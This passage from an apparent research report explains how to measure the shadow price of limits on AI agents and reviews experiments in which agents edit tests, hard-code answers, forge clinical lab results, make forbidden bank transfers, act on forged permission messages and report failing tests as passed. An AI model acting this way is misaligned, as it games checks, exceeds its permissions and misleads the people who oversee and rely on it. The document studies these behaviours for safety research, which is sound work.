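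Sulphur dioxide is also much easier to measure than the harm an agent does. Power plants in the American scheme had continuous monitors and faced a fine of $2,000 for each ton above their allowances, and nearly all of them complied. An agent may lower its measured harm by switching to a kind that its developers don't measure, which the plants couldn't do with sulphur dioxide.

Finally, permit trading gave economists a market price to look up, though an imperfect one. Coding agents have no market for permission to edit tests, so a tester has to estimate the shadow price by changing the limit and measuring how much the agent's performance changes.

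## How to measure the change on an actual agent

To find out whether a new tool or a stronger model raised the shadow price, a tester can run the agent in four conditions, or cells. The old and the new option set each run at the limit b and at a looser limit, b + δ. Using the average score in each cell, the change in the price is

[(new at b + δ − new at b) − (old at b + δ − old at b)] / δ.

Both pairs of runs should loosen the limit, because tightening it can give a different price at a corner.

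In the earlier debugger example, b is the share of runs, picked at random, in which the coding agent may edit the tests. If the agent is scored by the share of tests that pass, it averages 0.6 without the debugger and 0.8 with it when it works honestly, and it always scores 1 when it edits the tests.

| | b = 0.1 | b + δ = 0.3 | Gain from loosening | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the debugger | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
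| With the debugger | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The double difference is 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04. Dividing by δ = 0.2 gives a change in the price of −0.2.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran a larger version of this design with a time limit in place of a harm limit. They gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to solve scientific tasks, and also varied model size and how much information the model received. More time helped only the agents that had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A tester who loosened the limit only for a weak, poorly informed agent would have missed the benefit of extra time for other agents.

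### How many runs it takes

If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 400 independent runs has a standard error of 0.3/√400 = 0.015. The double difference combines four such averages, so its standard error is √4 × 0.015 = 0.03. The price change is the double difference divided by δ = 0.2, so its standard error is 0.03/0.2 = 0.15.

The debugger's estimated effect on the price would therefore be −0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.09, so the tester couldn't rule out that the price had stayed the same or risen slightly. The same 1,600 runs would show clearly that the debugger improves the score, since it adds 0.18 at b = 0.1, more than eight standard errors.

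A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. With 400 runs per cell, that is a double difference of 0.084, or a price change of 0.42. Detecting the debugger's effect with the same probability would take about 1,760 runs per cell.

Running all four cells on the same tasks makes the estimate more precise, because some tasks are hard in every cell and their difficulty cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two models. Here the tester would calculate a double difference for each task and then average over tasks. If scores on the same task have a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of cells, the standard error falls from 0.03 to 0.021.

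Running 31 tasks 13 times each gives a less precise estimate than 400 independent runs. In the coding experiment in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), repeating each task 13 times made the variance of the paired differences 2.4 to 12.4 times as large as it would have been with independent runs. The same inflation here would raise the standard error from 0.03 to between 0.046 and 0.106. As *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains, repeats average out an agent's inconsistency on each task but not the differences between tasks, so adding new tasks usually improves the estimate more than adding repeats.

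Each configuration still needs repeated runs. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variation in scores came from rerunning the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. A double difference has twice the variance of a single one, so each of the four cells would need about 18 runs to detect a 2-point double difference, or 72 to detect a 1-point one.

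### Letting the agent adapt

V(b) is the best performance the agent can achieve under limit b, so the agent must be free to change its behaviour when the limit changes. For example, the agent that merges unreviewed changes has performance 4x − x², where x is the number of changes merged, in hundreds. Under a limit of 1, it merges 100 changes. If the tester raises the limit to 1.1 but keeps the policy fixed, the agent still merges 100 and its performance doesn't improve, even though V rises by 0.19. Holding the policy fixed therefore understates both V at the looser limit and the shadow price. If the old agent adapts and the new one doesn't, the upgrade will seem to have lowered the price.

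The easiest way to let a language model adapt is to state the new limit in its prompt. The model may not use the extra allowance well, so the tester should try several prompts in each cell. To keep luck from inflating the winning score, the tester should try the same number in every cell, choose the best prompt on one set of tasks, and score it on another.

Retraining the agent at each limit gets closer to V but takes far more computation. Each training run also becomes the independent observation. If the tester trains one policy per cell, running that policy 400 times measures how good it is, but a second training run might have produced a better or worse one. Spoor and colleagues trained ten policies at every setting and still found large differences between them. Their 2,480 training runs used about 57,000 hours of processor-core time, even though the robots were small and simulated.

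Some agents can work under different limits without retraining. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent its remaining harm budget as an input. CLAUSE, the question-answering system from Zhao and colleagues, accepts a separate budget for each question. But it trains under limits on average use and can then apply hard caps to each question, so its scores under those caps may not lie on the V it trained for.

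### How far to loosen the limit

A larger δ reduces the noise, because the standard error of the price change is the standard error of the double difference divided by δ. But the experiment measures the average slope of V between b and b + δ, which can differ from the slope at b if V is curved.

The difference can even reverse the result. In the first section, upgrade A lowered the merging agent's shadow price from 2 to 1.5 at b = 1. With perfect data, the four-cell design would give a change of −0.5 + 0.75δ:

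| δ | Measured change in the price |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.43 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 1 | +0.25 |

A tester who raised the limit from 1 to 2 would wrongly conclude that the upgrade had raised the shadow price. Testing a third limit halfway between b and b + δ guards against this error. If the slopes over the two halves of the interval clearly differ, δ is too large.

When V is a straight line, δ can be as large as the limit allows. V is a straight line in the debugger example because the tester randomly chooses which runs get permission. The tester can compare runs in which the agent is never allowed to edit tests with runs in which it always is. δ is then 1, and the estimated price change is −0.2 with a standard error of only 0.03.

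### Making the limit hold

The score in a cell estimates V(b) only if the agent keeps to the limit, so the tester has to record harm as well as performance. An agent that exceeds the limit will get too high a score, and one that leaves much of its allowance unused may get too low a score. On one task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues' policies trained at a fixed multiplier averaged a harm of only 4.75. Where this happens, the tester can plot performance against measured harm for every cell and compare the slopes.

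A prompt is a weak way to enforce a limit. Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking agents to verify their answers did little to change how they did so, while giving them a verification tool changed it substantially. To limit test editing, the tester can make the test files writable in only a share b of the runs. To measure what the agent could gain by choosing when to cheat, the tester could instead give it ten edits to use across a hundred tasks.

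Discarding the runs that broke the rule makes the average score too high, because an agent will tend to cheat on the tasks it can't solve honestly and the remaining runs will be on easier ones. The tester should count unfinished runs as failures. If those runs are left out of the average, a looser limit can lower it by letting the agent finish harder tasks with low scores.

The tester also has to decide in advance whether the limit applies to the average or to every run. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the harm done by a simulated car during training. Under a standard method that controls average harm, the mean was 13.7, but the worst 1% of runs reached 83 or more. Under a method that enforces the limit on every run, the mean was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero. The second method's task score was slightly lower, 2.81 compared with 2.91.

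### Adding permitted and forbidden options separately

When an upgrade adds both within-limit and over-limit options, their effects on the shadow price can cancel and leave it unchanged. To detect this, the tester needs four option sets instead of two: the old set, the old set plus the new within-limit options, the old set plus the new over-limit options, and the old set plus both. Testing each set at two limits gives eight conditions.

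For the agent that ships features and bugs, raising the limit from 2 to 2.5 bugs a week adds 1 feature with the original modes, 0.5 with screened mode added, 1.5 with parallel mode added, and 1 with both. A four-cell test of the whole upgrade would therefore show no change in the price, while the eight cells show that screened mode lowers it by 1 feature per bug and parallel mode raises it by 1.

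A tester can easily separate the effects of new tools by switching them on one at a time, but a stronger model gets better at permitted and forbidden work together. Running the old and new models with forbidden actions blocked shows how much permitted work has improved. The tester can then let the new model use only the old model's forbidden methods, such as a fixed script for editing tests, to measure the shadow price without any new ways to cheat. Restoring full access shows how much the new ways add to that price.

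### Reading the price from a training run

If the developer trains the agent under a limit, the training code may already produce an estimate of the price. After each batch of runs, the usual rule updates the multiplier to

λ + η × (average harm − b), or to zero if that is negative,

where η is a small step size. Zhao and colleagues use this rule in CLAUSE for separate budgets on graph edits, interaction steps and tokens. They show that, under standard regularity conditions, the best multiplier on each budget equals the slope of V in that budget.

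Training has to reach that multiplier first. Zhao and colleagues' proof of convergence assumes the policy learns much faster than the multiplier changes, so the policy is always close to its best response to the current multiplier. The proof guarantees only that training ends at a policy that no small change would improve. A very different policy might still be better, and Lee warns that in that case the multiplier may not equal the slope of V.

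One of CLAUSE's results shows why an unfinished run misleads. In a test with a latency budget of 0.7, average latency was 0.738, and the system met its constraints only 34% of the time. The multiplier was 0.004, which Zhao and colleagues present as evidence of strong constraint learning because a rival method reached only 0.001. But the update rule keeps raising the multiplier as long as latency is over budget, so 0.004 was probably well short of its final value. With a step size of 0.01, an excess of 0.038 adds just 0.00038 per update.

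Until training converges, the multiplier depends on its starting value and how fast it is updated. The documentation for *Lagrangian Methods* in OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that results are sensitive to both settings. The multiplier can also drift if it keeps updating while the agent runs after training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, such a multiplier peaked on average within about the first ten episodes and then slowly declined. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model for only 20 steps with an adjustable multiplier, which rose while harm was over the limit and then fell, so the last value from such a run is not a reliable estimate of the shadow price. The same paper trained the model under several limits and found that helpfulness rose as the limit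 loosened. Those scores can be used to calculate directly how much helpfulness changes with the limit.

The multiplier may also swing up and down. Stooke and colleagues explain that the usual update rule adds up all past excess harm, so the multiplier overshoots before harm comes back under control. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this instability is a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

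Some swinging in the multiplier is unavoidable when the best policy is a random mix of modes. With a limit of 2 bugs a week and a penalty of 2 features per bug, careful and fast mode are equally good. A slightly higher penalty makes the agent always careful, with no bugs, and a slightly lower one makes it always fast, with 4 bugs a week. The multiplier therefore hovers around 2 while the agent switches back and forth, and the shadow price is the multiplier's average over many swings, not its last value. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the related point that the best multiplier may reveal little about the best policy.

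A careful tester would start one run with a high multiplier λ and another with a low one, and wait until the two multipliers reach the same value. The four cells can then be used to check that value, since loosening the limit by a small δ should raise performance by about λδ. Testers who can only use a finished model through its developer's interface can't read the multiplier, so they need the four cells.

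### How errors show in the data

Measured performance sometimes falls when the limit rises, even though V can't. Spoor and colleagues saw small dips in two of their eight tasks, which they suspected came from smoothing over very noisy training runs.

| Sign in the data | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier is still drifting when training ends | Training hasn't converged | Train for longer, from high and low starting values |
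| The multiplier swings around a steady level | Overshooting, or a best policy that is a lottery | Average over many swings |
| The multiplier stays at the maximum the software allows | The maximum is too low, or the agent can't meet the limit | Raise the maximum and check that some policy meets the limit |
| Average harm is above b | The limit isn't holding | Block the action instead of asking the agent to avoid it |
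| Harm stays below b, but performance rises at b + δ | The agent isn't using its whole allowance at b | Retrain or re-prompt it at b |
| Harm and performance are the same at both limits | The agent didn't adapt, or the limit doesn't bind | Retrain it at b + δ, and compare with a run that has no limit |
| Performance falls when the limit is loosened | Noise, or worse training at b + δ | Add runs, and try the policy from b at b + δ |
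| Performance at b falls after the upgrade | The agent uses the new tool badly, lost an old option or faces a stricter measure of harm | Check that the old policy still works and does the same harm |
| The price change reverses when δ is halved | V bends between the two limits, or noise | Use a smaller δ and more runs |

A null test can catch errors that leave no such sign. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For a shadow price, the tester would run the old agent in all four cells and label half the runs "new". If repeated null tests find a significant change much more than 5% of the time, the error bars are too small.

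Failing to find a change doesn't show that the price stayed the same. In the experiment with repeated coding tasks, a change of wording appeared to raise one model's correctness by 27.6 points, but the test could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more. To conclude that an upgrade didn't change the price, the tester should decide beforehand the largest change that counts as negligible, and collect enough runs for the whole confidence interval for the change to fit within that limit in either direction.

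## What experiments on AI agents have found

Most experiments on rule-breaking by AI agents report how often it happens. None of the experiments below uses the four-cell design, so none measures a shadow price, and the rate of rule-breaking is only indirect evidence of one. An agent has to notice a shortcut before it can take it, and whether it then does so depends on its training and on how strongly it holds to the rule. Two agents with the same options, limit and shadow price can therefore break rules at very different rates.

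Hack rates are more informative when researchers change what an agent can do but keep the same model. In the debugger example, the shadow price was the gap c − p, where c is the chance that the forbidden shortcut succeeds and p is the chance that honest work does. Making honest work harder lowers p and widens the gap, while making the shortcut harder to find or use lowers c and narrows it. If agents respond to what they would gain, hack rates should rise and fall with the gap.

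### New forbidden acts

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two models on requests to move money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment into smaller ones. Each model received the same requests in three setups: with no tools, with a transfer tool that let forbidden payments through, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. Each setup used 50 requests of each of five types, for a total of 1,500 runs across both models.

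The table gives the share of runs with a tool in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations. The direction of the effect fits the theory, since a forbidden transfer is an over-limit option and adding one can't lower the shadow price. But the result was almost guaranteed, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. A fairer comparison is with the advice the models gave when they had no tools. Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the policy, while Mistral 7B did so in 18% of the emergencies, the same as its violation rate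 with a tool.

Yu and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the arithmetic runs and completed them in 41%. They interpret the difference as a sign of intentions that outside enforcement had hidden. But 41% is exactly half of 82%, which is what we would get by counting completed transfers across all 100 runs when the tool blocked them in 50, so we may not be able to infer anything about intentions from the difference.

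The table is more useful as a warning that hack rates may not track a constraint's shadow price. The tool and the limit were the same in every row, yet Llama 3.1's hack rate ranged from 12% to 85%. It was lowest in emergencies, where a forbidden transfer would presumably have done the most good. Both models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current agents.

### Harder and easier honest work

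*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games. The agent could look through a set of files. One contained the answer, and another contained the game's source code, which had a bug the agent could exploit. Software recorded every use of a shortcut, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had cheated.

They then made three games harder in five steps. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret word, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the stack grew from three disks to seven. Five models played each version ten times, and for most models and games the hack rate rose with every step.

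This is close to a pure change in p, since the model and the shortcuts stayed the same. A second experiment changed c instead. The agent played a Wordle game whose answer was stored in a file. At the first of six levels the agent knew the file's location, and by the last the answer was encrypted and buried among decoys. Hack rates fell as the file became harder to reach. Two of the models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, always read the file when they knew where it was and never read it at any other level. They seem more likely to have failed to find the file than to have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

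With ten runs, a hack rate can have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single comparison. The standard Wordle prompt also didn't say that the other files were off limits. When Roth and colleagues explicitly banned hacking, all five models hacked less, but the rates didn't reach zero.

Honest work got easier in an experiment on machine-learning research. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to predict a target from 50 features, using tables of 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. The agents could check their score on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, an honest model could predict part of the target, but an agent could score better by finding near-copies of each test row in the training data and using their answers. This trick failed on a second test set, which the agents never saw, because it had no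 such copies.

Two language models acting as judges classified an average of 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data made the honest pattern easier to learn.

The way the data was built supports this. Each test row has four near-copies in the training set, so a table of 100 rows contains only 20 distinct cases, too few to estimate the effects of 50 features. A table of 10,000 rows contains 2,000 distinct cases, which is plenty, so increasing it to 100,000 rows adds little. The hack rate followed the same pattern, falling by 18 points between 100 and 10,000 rows and by 5 points between 10,000 and 100,000.

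However, one of the two tasks didn't follow the trend, even though more data helped honest work there just as much. Every row in that task carried a label for its source, such as a user or a device, so an agent only had to look up the label to find the near-copies, while in the other task it had to compare features to find them. Agents may take a shortcut this easy to see even when the honest alternative has improved.

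### No honest route

In the third BaitBench task, the labels were coin flips, so no legitimate model could expect to beat 50% accuracy, while an agent that copied the public labels could reach 100%. Despite this very wide gap, the judges found hacking in only 16.3% of runs.

Part of the explanation is that the judges didn't count every use of the test labels. Agents often read the labels and used them to choose between models, but the judges ignored this if the final solution didn't contain the leak and scored close to chance on the unseen data. The two judges also agreed less on this task than on the others, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%. The instructions may matter too, because they explicitly banned using the test labels but didn't mention near-copies in half the runs.

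As expected, coding agents have cheated more often when they had no honest way to pass the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems along with the files that tested their solutions. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. The table shows how often each agent hard-coded the expected answers instead of solving the problem.

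| Agent | 145 problems with sound tests | 9 problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

The percentages in the right-hand column correspond to four, three and two problems, so their exact values mean little, but the contrast is large for all three agents.

The left-hand column doesn't fit so well. Gemini made a legitimate but wrong attempt at 37.2% of the problems with sound tests, and Claude at 35.2%. Hard-coding some answers would have passed more tests on those problems, but the agents almost never did it. Perhaps they didn't realise they had failed, since they had only ten minutes. Or perhaps failing at a task doesn't push an agent towards cheating as much as finding that the tests are wrong does.

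### Adding an honest exit

ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, also has no honest way to pass. Zhong and colleagues added a permitted option: an agent that found an error in the task could flag it for human intervention, which ended the run. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, dropped from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

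The flag gives agents a new option within their limits, but whether it lowers the shadow price depends on what counts as performance. If only passing the tests counts, a flag scores zero, the same as an honest failure, and the shadow price doesn't change. If an agent treats a good report as a partial success, the flag raises the value of honest behaviour relative to cheating and lowers the shadow price. The large drop in cheating for the OpenAI models suggests that they value a report. But the flag also ended runs early. Without it, agents kept receiving messages about failed tests and could submit up to ten times, which gave them more chances to cheat.

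In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of these impossible tasks to the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents could always ask for clarification, escalate to a human, refuse or stop. In 150 runs with a single agent and no claim of permission, no agent edited the protected tests. In another 52 runs, the agent received a forged message claiming it had permission to edit the tests, and three agents did. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, undid its edit on the next turn.

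The other two cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a full command line and text editor both times. With those tools, Sol seriously considered the edit in five of seven runs and made it in two. With a narrower set of tools that made editing more laborious, it considered the edit in one of seven runs and never made it. This fits a rise in c, although the full set of tools also gave Sol more ways to do honest work.

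The exits may not explain the clean record in the other 150 runs. Zhang didn't test the same models without exits, and the prompt told the models from the start that the tests contained a contradiction. In ImpossibleBench, the agents had to find that out for themselves, often after several failures. Each combination of model, tools and message also had only two to seven runs.

### What happens inside a model before it cheats

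Repeated failure itself seems to matter. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern of internal activity that indicates a task is going badly. They had each model write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, then took the difference between the model's average internal activity in the two sets. None of the stories involved cheating.

They then tracked this pattern while the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B worked on impossible coding tasks. In runs that ended in cheating, the pattern grew from 3.8% to 6.1% of the total size of the model's activity over the ten turns before the model first edited a test. In runs without cheating, it hardly changed over the same period. After the model cheated, the pattern faded almost to the level seen on solvable tasks.

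Changing the pattern also changed how often Qwen cheated. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern reduced cheating to 39%. On another task, adding the same amount increased cheating from 41% to 87%. Qwen still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy after both changes, but it spent more time on honest fixes before giving up when the pattern was subtracted and less when it was added. A larger subtraction ended the cheating altogether, mostly because Qwen reported that failing tests had passed.

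The hack rate fell by 58 points while the agent's options, its limit and its view of the tests stayed the same, so the shadow price can't explain the drop. The agent responded differently to the gap.

Those figures come from one model and two tasks, and the other models differed. In OpenAI's smaller open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was strong in failing runs whether or not they ended in cheating. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, it rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench but not in a test built around a business assignment. Still, changing the pattern on that test suite suggested that it contributes to intentional cheating. In 73% of Qwen's runs without cheating, the pattern at some point reached the level at which Qwen cheated in other runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore see it as a pressure that makes cheating more likely, with no fixed threshold.

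### Stronger models on the same tasks

On a fixed set of solvable tasks, a stronger model succeeds honestly more often, so by the top-score bound it has less to gain from cheating, and we would expect hack rates to fall. In EvilGenie, they did fall among Anthropic's reasoning models as those models solved more of the problems, but Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all the developers. They also warn that hacking may have moved to harder tasks, which a fixed benchmark can't detect. We would expect that move if hacking depends on the gap between the top score and what a model can earn honestly, since a stronger model still has a wide gap on problems it can't solve.

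*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to offer more support. It had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined them. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models lost fewer points on the hidden ones. The loss grew with the size of the project, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code.

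Zhao and colleagues call this loss reward hacking, but most of it comes from features that don't work together. One database passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. An agent that writes such a program has tried to do the job and done it badly. *SpecBench* therefore measures how well the models build software more than how often they break rules.

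The deliberate exploits were rare, but for one of them we have scores for both routes. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Its first version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept the version with the higher visible score. The gap c − p on the visible tests was therefore 0.97 − 0.53 = 0.44. An agent able to write a complete compiler would have gained almost nothing from the table.

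Greater skill doesn't always let an agent reach its target within the rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent can reach a target by breaking a rule. In one, an agent must recruit at least 50 patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 patients in its database qualify. The model MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would pass the screening. A more capable agent can't find 20 more eligible patients either, so the shortfall from following the rules is about the same for every model that can do the basic work.

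Violation rates across 12 models nevertheless ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The most likely explanation is that the models differ in training and in commitment to the rules. Newer versions were no more reliable than their predecessors. Violation rates rose in four model families and fell in five. Only two of these changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

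The rate of rule-breaking also varied widely with the setting of the scenario. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when checking results for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when doing nearly the same job for a grant renewal. Li and colleagues used language models to judge the runs, without human checks, and ran each version of a scenario only once per model.

ImpossibleBench is the main case where stronger models generally cheated more. Its cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that an agent passes, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. Stronger models are probably better at making shortcuts work, which would raise their measured rate even if they tried to cheat no more often. This greater skill would raise c while p stays at zero, so the gap would widen here too.

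### Gap or capability

When researchers keep the model fixed and change the task, hack rates mostly follow the gap in difficulty between honest work and the shortcut, rising when honest work gets harder and falling when the shortcut gets harder. Differences in capability can't explain these changes, because the model is the same.

The pattern is much less clear across models. Roth and colleagues also ran 12 models on a full set of 21 games. The correlation between how often a model won without hacking and how often it hacked was about 0.3, or about 0.1 without Gemma, the weakest player, so capability predicts violations only very weakly here. The gap doesn't explain much of the variation between models either, as the clinical trial shows.

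A model's record on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its record on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hack rate of the seven agents in BaitBench, at 76.1%. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, the versions just before and after it, broke the rules in only 1.3% and 0.0% of Li and colleagues' scenarios. A model that would refuse to falsify medical records may not treat copying an answer from a similar row of data as a violation.

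Even when the set of models is fixed, agents sometimes make less use of the shortcut that offers the larger gain. In the full set of games, the planted answer files improved win rates more reliably than the bugs, so they offered the larger gain. But the 12 models exploited bugs in 34.8% of the runs that had bugs and opened answer files in only 12.7% of the runs that had files. The two shortcuts appeared in partly different games, and the files were well hidden, so many agents may never have found them.

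Raising the stakes barely changed hack rates either. Some of the prompts promised a reward for winning and a punishment for losing, or said that another model would replace the agent if it lost. An agent that cared about these outcomes would gain more from each extra win, so its shadow price would rise. But the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under these prompts. They may not have believed the threats, or the threats may have made them suspect a test.

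The kind of shortcut matters as well as the gain. Gabor and colleagues compared their nine faulty problems with the impossible versions of similar problems in ImpossibleBench. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 44% of the faulty ones but cheated on almost none of the impossible ones, although it had no reliable honest way to pass in either case. Their explanation is that the faulty tests often required one particular correct answer, while the impossible tests required a wrong one. A model may refuse to hard-code a false answer even when it would hard-code a true one for the same score.

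## What a higher or lower shadow price says about the risk of violation

The shadow price measures what an agent would gain by going slightly over its limit. Whether it does so also depends on what deters it, which could be a fine, a penalty in training, or a learned reluctance to break rules.

### When the price decides what an agent does

Suppose an agent counts each unit of harm over the limit as a loss of w points of performance. Going slightly over the limit gains it λ points per unit, so it breaks the limit if λ is greater than w and otherwise complies.

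Take the agent that ships features and bugs under a limit of 2 bugs a week, and let w, the penalty for each bug over the limit, be 2.5 features. With its original modes, the shadow price is 2, which is below w, so the agent complies. Adding screened mode lowers the price to 1, and the agent still complies. Adding parallel mode instead raises the price to 3, which is above w, so the agent runs parallel mode every week and ships 13 features and 3 bugs. After the penalty for the extra bug, it is left with 10.5 features, compared with 10 if it had complied. If it has both added modes, the price is 2 again and the agent complies, even though it can still carry out every forbidden plan.

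Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this rule for each step of training. If the penalty per unit of excess harm is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the problem with a hard limit. But nobody knows the multiplier in advance, and too large a penalty makes the training steps less accurate. A developer who keeps the old penalty after an upgrade is assuming that the multiplier hasn't risen above it.

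The penalty also has to apply at full strength from the first bit of excess harm. *CSPO* (2026) points out that a smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, usually matches a hard limit only if its weight is infinite. Suppose the agent that merges unreviewed changes has a limit of 100 and loses 9 times the square of its excess, measured in hundreds of changes. It merges 110, but would merge about 108 after upgrade A, which lowered the price from 2 to 1.5, and about 112 after upgrade B, which raised the price to 3. This agent always exceeds the limit a little, and in this example it does so by more when the price is higher.

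An agent that treats the rule as absolute complies whatever the shadow price is, even at 300, when complying means giving up a lot.

A tester can estimate w by varying the shadow price. If an agent complies at a price of 2 and violates at 3, its w is somewhere in between. But w can change. When researchers cut Qwen's cheating by 58 points by altering its internal activity, its shadow price stayed the same, so under this model its w must have risen. An upgrade that retrains the agent could change both w and the shadow price.

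### A fixed cost for any breach

Under American fuel-economy rules, carmakers chose between complying and paying a penalty. In the 1990s, each carmaker's new cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon. A carmaker that still fell short after using any credits from other years paid $50 per vehicle for each mile per gallon of the shortfall.

*Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards* (Jacobsen, 2012) sorts the carmakers into three groups. Toyota and Honda beat the standard every year, so its shadow price for them was zero. BMW and Mercedes missed it every year from 1987 and paid about $500 million in fines. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler just met it. Using data from 1997 to 2001, Jacobsen estimates what meeting a standard one mile per gallon stricter would have cost these three. The estimates for their cars and light trucks range from $52 per vehicle for Ford's cars to $438 for General Motors'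 cars.

If the fine had been the only cost of a breach, General Motors should have paid it. Jacobsen argues that any violation also carries a fixed cost in lawsuits, lost political goodwill and damage to the firm's image. This cost may be higher for American firms, which have more use for political goodwill in Washington. He couldn't measure it directly, and assumes it was large enough to explain why the firms complied. The case shows that a shadow price far above the fine doesn't guarantee a violation, but it doesn't independently test Jacobsen's explanation.

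A fixed cost would also change the feature-shipping agent's decision. With parallel mode, the agent was only 0.5 features a week better off breaking the limit. If any breach carried a fixed cost above 0.5 features a week, on top of the penalty per bug, the agent would comply even at a price of 3.

### Why large violations depend on the total gain

Sometimes the penalty for a breach is the same whatever its size, for example if developers shut down any agent they catch. An agent that breaches the limit then has no reason to stop at a small excess. It compares the penalty with everything it could gain by ignoring the limit, which is the total loss the constraint imposes on it.

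The table compares a penalty of 2.5 features for each bug over the limit with a flat penalty of 3.5 features a week for any breach.

| Modes available | Shadow price | With 2.5 per extra bug | Total cost of the constraint | With a flat 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, fast | 2 | Complies | 4 | Violates |
| With screened added | 1 | Complies | 2 | Complies |
| With parallel added | 3 | Violates | 3 | Complies |
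| With both added | 2 | Complies | 2 | Complies |

Parallel mode makes the agent start breaking the rule under one penalty and stop breaking it under the other. So to predict what an upgrade will do, we need to know both how the upgrade changes V and how the agent's penalty grows with the size of the breach.

If the agent can use lotteries and the penalty is per unit, the shadow price is enough to determine whether the penalty deters even large violations. Lotteries make V concave, so each further unit of harm gains the agent no more than the first, and a penalty that deters a small violation also deters a large one.

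That reasoning fails when the limit applies to each act. The agent in the earlier example scored 60 for honest work, 70 for skipping the slow tests and 100 for editing the tests. Under a limit of 3 units of harm per act, its shadow price was zero. If the agent loses 10 points for each unit over the limit, it will still edit the tests. Doing so causes 5 units of harm, 2 over the limit, so the agent loses 20 points but gains 30 compared with skipping the slow tests. The smallest penalty that would stop it is 15 points per unit, which is Kim and Cho's average shadow price.

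### The best permitted alternative

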